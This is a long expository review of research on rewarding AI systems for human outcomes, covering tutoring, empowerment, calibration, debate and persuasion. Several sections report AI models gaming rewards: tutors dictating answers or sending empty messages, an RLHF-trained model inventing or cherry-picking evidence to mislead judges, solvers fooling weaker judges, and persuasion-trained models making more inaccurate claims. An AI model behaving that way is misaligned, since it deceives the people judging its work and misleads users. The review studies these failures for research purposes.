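Without the gates, the tutor gave the solution about twice as often and the student's gain hardly changed, so the learning-gain reward alone couldn't distinguish teaching from giving the answer. Hiding the tutor's words removes the incentive to give the answer but doesn't penalize doing so, and a language model starts with a strong tendency to answer questions.

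The 13 percent in the bottom row is misleadingly low because that version of the tutor sent the student an empty message, which can't give anything away, in 27 percent of its turns. In those turns it reasoned for so long that it ran out of space.

These comparisons come from one model size, one training run per version and one saved copy of each model. The gap between 61 and 31 percent is much larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test problems, which is about 4 points either way. That margin doesn't include variation between training runs. Macina and colleagues say the comparisons show which behaviour each part affects but don't establish that each part is necessary.

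The simulated gain is also a poor way to rank tutors. All the competent ones, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 0.19 and 0.29. The tutor from the 2025 study gave away solutions in 83 percent of dialogues and still scored 0.13, because the student improves somewhat just by working through a similar problem. Its untrained starting model scored 0.14, so the earlier training did not measurably improve its score on new problems. On the original problems, the trained tutor scored 0.22 and the starting model 0.18.

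The two studies' rates of giving away solutions aren't comparable. The same untrained model gave away the solution in 29 percent of dialogues by the 2025 study's count and 93 percent by the 2026 study's, probably in large part because the later study's judge also flags tutors for naming the method too early.

The largest tutor provides the best evidence for the method. Training raised its gain on new problems from 0.22 to 0.29, but its gain on the original problems rose only from 0.44 to 0.46. It gave away solutions in 9 percent of dialogues both before and after training.

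The hidden-words test had loopholes too. During development, some tutors told students the answer and asked them to repeat it, which put the answer into the students' own messages. Others sent messages with no content and got credit for the gain the student made unaided. The final gates reject dialogues in which the tutor dictates or never engages with the problem, and the researchers also read conversations to check for such tricks.

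### Moves that training added and removed

The reward doesn't refer to any teaching technique, so changes in technique after training give some idea of what the reward favours. Macina and colleagues tested the largest tutor and its untrained version on 100 situations from real tutoring transcripts, with a different model as the student. A judge then sorted each tutor's moves into 13 types.

After training, the tutor asked for justification in 21.8 percent of its moves, up from 9.0 percent, and asked guiding questions in 41.4 percent, up from 23.2 percent. Explanations fell from 18.5 to 3.9 percent of moves, and giving the answer fell from 15.5 to 2.2 percent. When one student had to say which of two sequences was arithmetic, the untrained tutor explained that one adds 2 each time and the other multiplies by 2. The trained tutor asked what the key difference was, and the student gave the explanation.

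The gates penalise giving answers, so those falls are no surprise. The rise in requests for justification was less predictable, since a tutor could pass the gates with hints or analogies instead. Such requests make sense under this test because they lead students to write justifications in their own words, which they can reread later. The tutor may not have found this approach entirely by itself, since its instructions during training stated that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words.

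Training also made the tutor stop setting the student independent work, which fell to 0 percent of moves. Good human tutors gradually withdraw their help so that students learn to manage alone, but the benefit comes over many problems, and each training dialogue covers only one. Suppose that leaving the student to work alone lowers the score on the next test by 0.05 and raises it by 0.04 on each of the five tests after that. Over six tests this adds 0.15, but the reward includes only the first test, so training discourages it. Training on a series of problems wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the simulated student starts afresh on each problem and would also need to carry something over from one to the next.

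Praise and encouragement stayed rare, at about 2 percent, because the reward doesn't depend on them. The student in training is a frozen language model, which doesn't get discouraged and give up the way a thirteen-year-old might.

Careful instructions can achieve some of what training does. With a plain prompt, the largest trained tutor scored 0.44 for how far it pushed students to reason rigorously, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 0.48. When the prompt also described what the benchmark rewards, Claude's score rose to 0.92 and the trained tutor's only to 0.67. The trained tutor has two advantages: it behaves reasonably well without such a prompt, and it needs much less reasoning per message.

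Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025), in *TeachLM*, fine-tuned models on more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one sessions from Polygence, the tutoring company where two of them work, without using a reward for learning gains. In tests with a simulated student, the student's share of the talking doubled, and conversations had 50 percent more turns. Neither figure measures learning, and a student can talk a great deal without learning much. Imitating human tutors also copies their weaknesses. In Macina and colleagues' transcripts, tutors used about 29 percent of their moves to give answers or solve the problem together with the student. Polygence's tutors may do better, since most hold or are working towards advanced degrees.

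### How good is the simulated student?

Training tutors on simulated students assumes that what helps a language model also helps a child. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) warns that nobody can tell whether such a tutor is reliable without thoroughly checking the simulated students. One known mismatch is that people improve quickly at first with practice and then more slowly, a pattern that language models playing students don't easily reproduce. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) traces this difficulty to a gap between what a model can do and what the learner it plays is supposed to know. For example, a model that has mastered percentages has to act as though it hadn't, and then as though it were learning them.

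Researchers have tried to solve this problem in different ways. Macina and colleagues used a weak model as the student without asking it to act confused, so its mistakes are real, though they may differ from those children make. *PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor to teach by asking questions, using a simulator that separates what the student understands from what the student decides to do.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, instead trained simulators on records of real learners, who were chess players, people learning to write English, and mathematics students. One person's records are too few to train a model on, so they first trained a general simulator for each subject on many learners and then adapted copies of it to 60 individuals. They score a simulator on two measures:

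- Behavioural fidelity is how well its responses match what the real person did. In chess, it is the share of positions in which the simulator picks the move that the player actually made.
- Guidance responsiveness is how often the simulator switches from a wrong response to the correct one after reading a tutor's guidance.

The chess results show why they wanted both. Maia2 is a model that predicts human moves from a player's rating, and GPT-5.4 played the role of the student, using the player's history.

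| Chess simulator | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Maia2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Maia2 imitates chess players fairly well but can't process advice. GPT-5.4 can, but it plays unlike the person it is imitating. StudentSim also led on both measures in English and mathematics, though in mathematics its fidelity was only slightly higher than GPT-5.4's (0.64 against 0.61).

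One weakness of the second measure as a test of realism is that it compares the simulator's new response with the correct one, not with what the real student did after the same advice. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the advice afterwards, so there is no record of how the student reacted to it. A simulator could get a perfect score of 1 by understanding every explanation at once, which no real class does.

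Yang and colleagues then used the general chess simulator to train a tutor. In each round, the tutor is given a position and a real player's bad move, and writes advice. Given the advice, the simulator chooses a new move, and a chess engine calculates how much better it is. Eight competitive players rated the tutor against two others, without knowing which was which.

| Tutor's training | Advice free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
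|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The more realistic simulated student may not explain all of the last tutor's gains, because that tutor's reward also had two extra parts. One penalised advice that misdescribed the board, and the other scored whether the advice followed the intended teaching style. These relate directly to what the first and third columns measure, where the tutor gained most. On quality of guidance, to which neither part applied so directly, its lead over the GPT-5.4 version was 0.23 points on a five-point scale, from 74 ratings. Yang and colleagues attribute all the gains to the simulator because both extra parts use its internal representations. Testing a tutor trained with the simulator but without the extra parts would have shown how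 much each contributed.

The chess reward also resembles the 2025 mathematics reward. The student faces the same position again with the advice in view, so a tutor can earn full marks by naming the best move. The part of the reward that scores teaching style may discourage this, as the judges did in the mathematics study. Nobody tested whether players who used the tutor later played better, which only trials with real students can show.

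### Empowerment as an objective

A test needs someone to decide what the student should learn. For a general assistant, whose users want thousands of different things, some researchers would rather reward whatever increases a person's power to shape what happens next. They call this empowerment and measure it with mutual information, a quantity from information theory:

I(action; later state) = H(later state) − H(later state | action)

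H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula measures how much knowing a person's action reduces uncertainty about what follows.

Suppose someone picks one of four doors at random. If the doors lead to four different rooms, the room is uncertain by 2 bits beforehand and by 0 bits once we know the door, so the mutual information between door and room is 2 bits. If all four doors lead to the same room, it is 0, because the choice makes no difference. If two doors lead to the same room and the other two each lead to a different one, it is 1.5 bits.

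The original 2005 definition takes the highest value that any way of choosing could give. In the last case this is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which the person gets by visiting each of the three rooms equally often. Effective empowerment, a later and more practical version, takes the value given by how the person actually chooses.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this to programming assistants that suggest code as a person types. Such assistants often start well but keep going past the point where the programmer has a decision to make, so the programmer has to find and fix a wrong guess. The researchers wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops at the decision.

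The method needs no ratings and no simulated user during training. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each next piece of the real program. It then multiplies these probabilities and keeps the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold. For example, if the pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, the running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.83 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.80, the continuation ends after the fourth piece, just before the programmer did something hard to predict. The assistant learns to write those four pieces and stop.

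The link to empowerment is that an action can't carry more information about the future than it contains itself:

I(next piece of code; future code) ≤ H(next piece of code)

When the next piece of text is easy to predict, its entropy is low, and typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over the program. If the assistant writes that text, the programmer gets sooner to choices that might matter. However, the inequality doesn't guarantee that text with high entropy gives the programmer much influence. For example, whether a programmer names a variable "total" or "result" is hard to predict but makes no difference to what the program does, and the method would still stop there.

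Ellis and colleagues first tested their assistants with a language model in the programmer's place. Their main score counts only correct programs and reduces the credit for each piece of text that the programmer has to read or write. They chose it over the number of accepted suggestions because a suggestion can look right and still introduce a bug. The new method beat all the alternatives on this score, and one assistant more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative.

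They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to short suggestions.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
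| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The 78 percent is 14 of 18 people, which would be unlikely by chance. Eleven found the new assistant's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The new assistant also made fewer and much shorter suggestions, so people may simply have liked being interrupted less. In the simulated tests, it did better than assistants trained to write short suggestions of a fixed length, but the human study didn't include those assistants.

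The human study also used a far looser threshold. After a pilot, the researchers let each suggestion continue until its total probability fell to about 6 percent, compared with 80 percent in the simulated tests. Suggestions at the looser threshold include much that the programmer might have written differently.

This is a promising way to make an assistant less intrusive, but the study measured only people's preferences and what they did with suggestions. It didn't test whether they understood their programs better or could write the next one alone.

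### Do more options always mean more benefit?

Empowerment measures how many states a person can bring about, regardless of whether the person wants them. A corridor with eight empty rooms offers 3 bits of empowerment, while a corridor with two rooms offers only 1 bit, even if one room contains medicine the person needs. According to *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026), this doesn't matter if rewards are spread uniformly over the possible states, because higher empowerment then guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. The paper also reports a strong correlation between empowerment and success in text games and web tasks, but those tests measured AI agents' power over their own surroundings. A person's needs are much less evenly spread than the goals in such tests.

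Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace states with goals. For each goal that someone might have, they estimate the chance that the person would attain it, given how people really behave, and count later success for slightly less. Then

power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of attaining the goal)²

Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50 percent chance at each of four goals has log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours options that a person can rely on, so a feature that nobody can work out how to use adds little power.

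This helps when people are better off with fewer options. Kleinberg and colleagues' party guest wanted someone to take the crisps away, and a gambler might similarly ask an assistant to block betting sites. Suppose that without the block, the gambler can certainly bet but has only a 30 percent chance of achieving each of three other goals, such as paying the rent. Ignoring the discount for delay, the sum is 1 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.27, or 0.34 bits. With the block, the gambler can't bet but has a 90 percent chance of achieving each of the other goals, so the sum is 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, or 1.28 bits. By this measure, the block gives the gambler more power.

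But if we list only one other goal, the sums are 1.09 without the block and 0.81 with it, so the block appears harmful. All goals on the list count equally, so the result depends on how finely the designer divides the goals. Heitzig and Potham want the AI system to avoid guessing what people really want, but whoever writes the list still has to answer part of that question. They prove which formulas follow from their assumptions, work through simple situations, and leave tests of the method to a companion paper.

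More options for one person can also mean fewer for another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants to increase one simulated person's empowerment in small grid worlds with movable boxes, where a second person was also trying to get around. In 27 to 96 percent of the worlds, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the second person had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted differently, for example at random. Similarly, an office assistant could keep its manager's calendar flexible by reserving all the good meeting rooms, leaving none for colleagues.

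Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this by giving more weight to people with less power. In the simplest version of their formula, the power of a group is −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−power) over its members. A pair of people with 3 bits and 1 bit has a group power of 0.68, while a pair with 2 bits each has a group power of 1.

Empowerment also doesn't protect a person's values. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who discusses an environmental question with an assistant before submitting a public comment. If the assistant pushes them into a view that isn't theirs, they can still submit any comment they like, but the paper counts them as disempowered because their action no longer reflects their values.

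For the student with the jacket problem, the main difficulty is that empowerment counts what the student can do with the assistant's help. Suppose the student can complete any of 16 assignments with the assistant but only 2 alone. The student's empowerment is then 4 bits with the assistant and 1 bit without it. If the assistant always writes the whole solution, empowerment with the assistant stays at 4 bits even if the student forgets how to do the 2 assignments they could once do alone. To reward skill, a developer would have to calculate empowerment for a time when the assistant is unavailable, much as Macina and colleagues hide the tutor's words before the test.

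### Scoring replies for how they support human agency

Empowerment is hard to measure in ordinary conversation, so Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) score replies in *HumanAgencyBench* for six behaviours that they expect to support it. They derived these behaviours from theories of agency, and they define human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future by acting in their environment. They had a language model write 500 test messages for each behaviour, then tested 25 models, the newest from 2025.

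| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for the missing information that matters most | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts an unusual value that the user holds | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
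| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become a partner or a personal adviser | 33.0% |

Each reply starts with 10 points, and another language model makes deductions. In one test of learning, a statistics student asks why a certain measure keeps falling as they add variables, and asks the assistant not to explain it directly. A reply loses 7 points for giving the full answer, 5 for offering a method that requires no thought, 4 for asking no guiding questions, and 2 for giving no direction for further learning. One model did all four, a total deduction of 18 points, and scored 0. Another suggested an experiment, asked what the student noticed, and scored 10.

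The typical reply in this category explained every step and then gave the answer, although the user had asked for guidance. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, averaged 62 percent, and GPT-5 averaged 43 percent. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, so a single ranking would hide differences between categories.

To check the scoring, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judge model's agreement with the average person was 0.58, while one person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. People seem to differ widely on what supports agency, and some disagreements are reasonable. For example, someone who knows that their question is vague may prefer one good guess to a clarifying question.

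Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to use the benchmark's scores as training targets. The benchmark scores one reply at a time and doesn't track what the user does next, so a model could learn to end every explanation with a guiding question that the student has no reason to answer. The tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained only to score well with its judges shows why this is a concern.

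## Training systems to change what users believe

The tutors in the previous section earned their reward through tests with an answer key. Developers can often test beliefs in the same way. A person reads an assistant's reply and answers a question on the subject, and a program scores the answer. The effect of the training depends heavily on how the program scores answers, because a developer can reward the assistant when the reader believes the truth, when the reader's confidence fits the evidence, or when the reader moves towards a view that someone chose in advance.

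### One question, three rewards

Suppose a hiker asks whether a mountain hut will be open in mid-October. The assistant can find only last year's dates and a recent photo, and given evidence like this, huts are open 70 percent of the time. The hiker initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance the hut will be open, then adopts whatever confidence the reply conveys.

| Reply | Hiker's belief that the hut is open | Average belief in the true answer | Average log score | Movement towards "open" |
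|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's open" | 95% | 0.68 | −0.93 | +45 points |
| "About 70 percent likely" | 70% | 0.58 | −0.61 | +20 points |
| "I can't tell" | 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |

Average belief in the true answer is the probability the hiker gives to the true answer, averaged over the possible outcomes. For the flat "yes", it is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. A developer who rewards this average will get an assistant that overclaims, because whenever one answer is more likely than the other, the average rises as the hiker becomes more confident in the more likely answer.

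The log score is the natural logarithm of the same probability. A hiker who is 95 percent sure scores −0.05 if the hut is open and −3.00 if it is closed, so the rare mistake brings a large penalty. This makes the log score a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probability. The Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, is also proper. The three replies have average Brier scores of 0.27, 0.21 and 0.25, where lower is better.

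The last column is a persuasion reward, which the hut's owner might choose in order to get bookings. Here it happens to favour the same reply as the reward for believing the truth. If such huts were open only 30 percent of the time, the truth reward would favour a flat "no", but the persuasion reward would still favour a flat "yes".

### Linguistic calibration

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, used the log score as a training reward. They call a model linguistically calibrated for a reader if its text lets that reader make calibrated forecasts. For example, 40 percent of the answers to which the reader assigns a 40 percent probability should be right.

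They trained Llama-2-7B in two steps. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same trivia topic, and a second model merged them into one, turning frequency into confidence. If nine paragraphs in ten named the same band, the merged paragraph might give that band 90 percent. Llama learned to imitate these merged paragraphs. The second step was reinforcement learning:

1. The model receives an open request, such as to write a paragraph about the subject of a trivia question.
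2. A reader sees the paragraph and the question, and gives a probability to each possible answer.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

Human readers would have been too slow and expensive for this, so Band and colleagues trained two small models to replace them. One picks out the candidate answers in the paragraph, and the other assigns a probability to each. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so a paragraph could have scored well by making every candidate look likely. To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty that grows with the distance between the total and 1, and proved that a large enough penalty makes the score strictly proper again.

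They then tested the result on people, telling them to ignore anything they already knew. People who read the calibrated model's paragraphs made much better-calibrated forecasts than people who read paragraphs from a model trained only to include the correct answer, and they were right at least as often. The advantage also held for science and biomedical questions, which the researchers tested with simulated readers.

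The model also stated its confidence when writing short biographies, a task it hadn't trained on. It wrote that it was 75 percent confident that Rory Byrne, a designer of Formula 1 cars, had been chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and that it was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne comes from South Africa, so although the model disclosed its doubt, both options it gave the reader were wrong. Band and colleagues also think the model's higher accuracy on biographies comes partly from making vaguer claims, which are easier to get right and which a scoring rule penalises only if somebody asks the reader a precise question.

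### The model's forecast and the reader's

Other researchers apply scoring rules to the model's own forecasts, so training needs no reader. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes training with the Brier score on questions about future events. One model with 14 billion weights matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. The survey also warns that rewarding a model based on a single event can teach it to rationalise whatever happened.

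The most common reward for checkable questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that this works badly here because it trains the model only for accuracy, which is likely to make it overconfident. The paper describes an alternative in which the model picks an answer at random according to its own probabilities. If the model gave that answer probability p, its reward is 1 − p if the answer is right and −p if it is wrong.

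In the hut example, a model that gives "open" a probability of 95 percent receives an average reward of 0.7 − 0.95 = −0.25 when it picks "open" and 0.3 − 0.05 = +0.25 when it picks "closed", so training lowers its confidence in "open". At 70 percent, both averages are zero, and training no longer shifts its confidence on average. On average, this reward moves the model's weights in the direction that improves its Brier score.

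A well-calibrated model can still leave its reader with badly calibrated beliefs. Suppose the model estimates a 70 percent chance and writes "quite likely", which the reader takes to mean 90 percent. The model's forecast has an average log score of −0.61, but the reader's has −0.76, which is worse than the −0.69 from always guessing 50 percent. Only a reward based on the reader's beliefs would reflect the misunderstanding.

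### Rewarding a speaker for where the listener looks

People have to understand a statement before they can believe it, and their eye movements give some evidence of whether they have understood. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a speaker model to describe an object in a picture so that a listener can find it. They first used 16,982 recorded gaze paths to train a separate model to predict where a person looks after each word. They then used this simulated listener to train the speaker model.

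The researchers compared several rewards. One pays for the whole description if the predicted gaze reaches the object at any point. Another pays for each word by how much closer it brings the gaze:

reward for a word = (distance before the word − distance after it) / distance at the start

If the gaze starts 400 pixels from a bowl and the word "left" brings it within 100, that word earns a reward of 0.75. For comparison, Wright and Suhr trained a speaker without gaze, rewarding it only when a simulated listener pointed at the right object. They then tested the speakers on people, who heard a description and clicked on the picture.

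| Speaker | Found by human listeners | Words | Seconds to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze reaches the object at any point | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze gets closer with each word | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Listener points at the right object, no gaze | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| A person | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Rewarding only the result gave the most successful descriptions, but they were longer than before training. Rewarding progress word by word cut them to about a quarter of their length, while success stayed about the same. The shorter descriptions were more often ambiguous.

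Like linguistic calibration, this reward has the advantage of depending on what the listener comes to believe instead of on whether the listener likes the description. It also shows which words helped, whereas a quiz gives one score for the whole text. But it measures only whether the listener understood which object the speaker meant, and a listener can understand a statement that is false.

### Answers that are harder to check

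When a developer rewards a model for approval instead of accurate forecasts, the model can earn more reward by making its mistakes harder to see. In the experiments with stories and programs described in the section on ratings, Wen and colleagues measured how often people misjudged the model's work before and after RLHF.

| Task | Misjudged before RLHF | Misjudged after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
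| Stories, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The judges' error rate was 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance. They reported that the trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence from the stories. After training, its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

The judges also stated how confident they were, but their pay gave them a reason to exaggerate. For programs, a correct verdict earned $9 at 100 percent confidence and $4 at 75 percent, while a wrong one earned $1 at 100 percent and $2 at 75 percent. A judge who is 70 percent sure can therefore expect $6.60 on average for claiming 100 percent confidence and $3.40 for claiming 75 percent. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a proper scoring rule and say they wanted to discourage noncommittal answers. The judges' confidence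 is therefore weak evidence of how much the model misled them.

The reanalysis by Chandna and colleagues, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, gives further reasons for caution. When they reran the original training on stories, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 percent of its answers. On the programming task, the set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length. The model may have written dense, unreadable code to stay under that limit.

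Separate evidence suggests that training can make answers harder to check even when the reward is accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but people given 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less reliable, because the model had started solving each problem several times in increasingly unintelligible text.

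Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover plays one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Each solution's reward depends on how far its verifier score lies above the average for that problem:

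- If a solution scores 1.5 above average and is correct, it earns +1.5 in the helpful role and −1.5 in the sneaky role.
- If it scores 1.5 above average and is wrong, the signs swap.
- If it scores below average, it earns −1 in either role.

After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier from scratch, adding the newest tricks to its examples. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover took longer and longer to find errors that got past the verifier. By the end, people checked the helpful solutions as reliably as they had checked the untrained model's. The model also solved far more problems than before training, though fewer than a model trained only for correctness, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but failed with a verifier ten times smaller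 or as large as the prover.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. In every round, the prover learned to write persuasive solutions that were wrong more than 80 percent of the time. Retraining the verifier on these solutions made it harder to fool, but a small pilot study, which they consider flawed, found no clear improvement in how well people could judge the solutions. The roles in the main game and the verifier's training both depend on knowing the right answers.

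### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to help a judge who doesn't know the answers. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks the winner. Each system is rewarded for winning, so it tries to persuade the judge. Irving and colleagues hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make telling the truth the winning strategy.

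Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the newest test with people, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten unfamiliar subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Some participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others instead questioned a single AI consultant that argued for either the true statement or the false one.

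| What participants saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise in accuracy after debate is unlikely to be chance, but the comparison with the consultant is weaker than it looks. The debate group started below 50 percent, and when people are partly guessing, their accuracy tends to move back towards 50 percent when they are asked again. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that the final gap of 9 points could easily be luck. Readers of the debates were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Combining several people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3 percent, but letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve it.

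An earlier experiment gives firmer support for the comparison. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing a consultant. The consultant reduced accuracy most among people who began with mainstream scientific views, from 65.5 to 52.6 percent when it argued against their first opinion.

For training, developers would mostly use AI judges, since few people could read millions of debates. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest a reason, though they tested only five pairs of models, too few to establish a rule. On code and logic puzzles, adding a critic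 helped the judge in three of the pairs, mainly by reducing the share of wrong answers it accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

None of these experiments trained the debaters to win, and debate is most likely to go wrong when they are. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model acted as both the solver of hard mathematics problems and the critic of the solutions, and a weaker model judged. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

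Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and then stayed near the peak. Training on the right answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

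The success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic's objections grew longer, and it won nearly every debate because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

### Training for persuasion

The largest experiments on persuasion tested the effects of rewarding models for changing people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect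 is the difference between participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. They had a model imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the person's opinion. With this second method, the system wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. The effects on open models without a commercial developer's post-training were as follows.

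| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the reply with the highest predicted shift | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |

Picking replies by reward raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching one version of the much larger GPT-4o. The gain on commercial models was smaller, about 0.6 points. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so reinforcement learning on the same reward might increase the effect more.

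Accuracy fell even though the reward model had no information about it, apparently as a side effect of arguing with as many facts as possible. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points, but models pressed for more claims also got more of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a newer GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 percent. The errors themselves don't seem to make a model more persuasive, since telling one model to make up information produced more false claims but no more persuasion. This suggests that a developer could penalise false claims without giving up much persuasive power.

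Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. When the researchers combined everything that increased persuasion, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 29.7 percent of claims inaccurate. About 40 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Participants were paid, and it isn't clear how many people would finish such a conversation without payment.

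The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments with 2,190 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, compared with a control group that chatted about something else, and the drop had not faded ten days or two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

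Measured by persuasion, this system did the same thing as those in the British studies and moved people towards a position the researchers had chosen, but here the evidence supported that position. In later experiments, Costello and other colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. When it was told to use only accurate information, it was much less persuasive in arguing for the conspiracies. Checking individual claims therefore gives some protection, although a selection of true facts can still mislead.

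### When nobody has the answer key

A scoring rule protects the reader only if the assistant can't influence what counts as the correct answer. Suppose nobody can find out whether the hut was open, so the developer asks a panel of people who have read the assistant's reply and treats their answers as correct. After a flat "yes", the hiker is 95 percent sure and 95 percent of the panel says "open", for an average log score of −0.20. After the honest "about 70 percent", both figures are 70 percent and the score is −0.61. An equally convincing flat "no" would also score −0.20. The log score is still proper, but it now rewards the assistant for convincing people, whether or not what it says is true.

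The developer can remove this incentive by showing the panel the evidence without the reply, much as Liang and colleagues kept the shop assistant's claims out of their world model. But on a moral or political question, where no later event settles who was right, the reward would train the system to move readers towards the panel's opinion.

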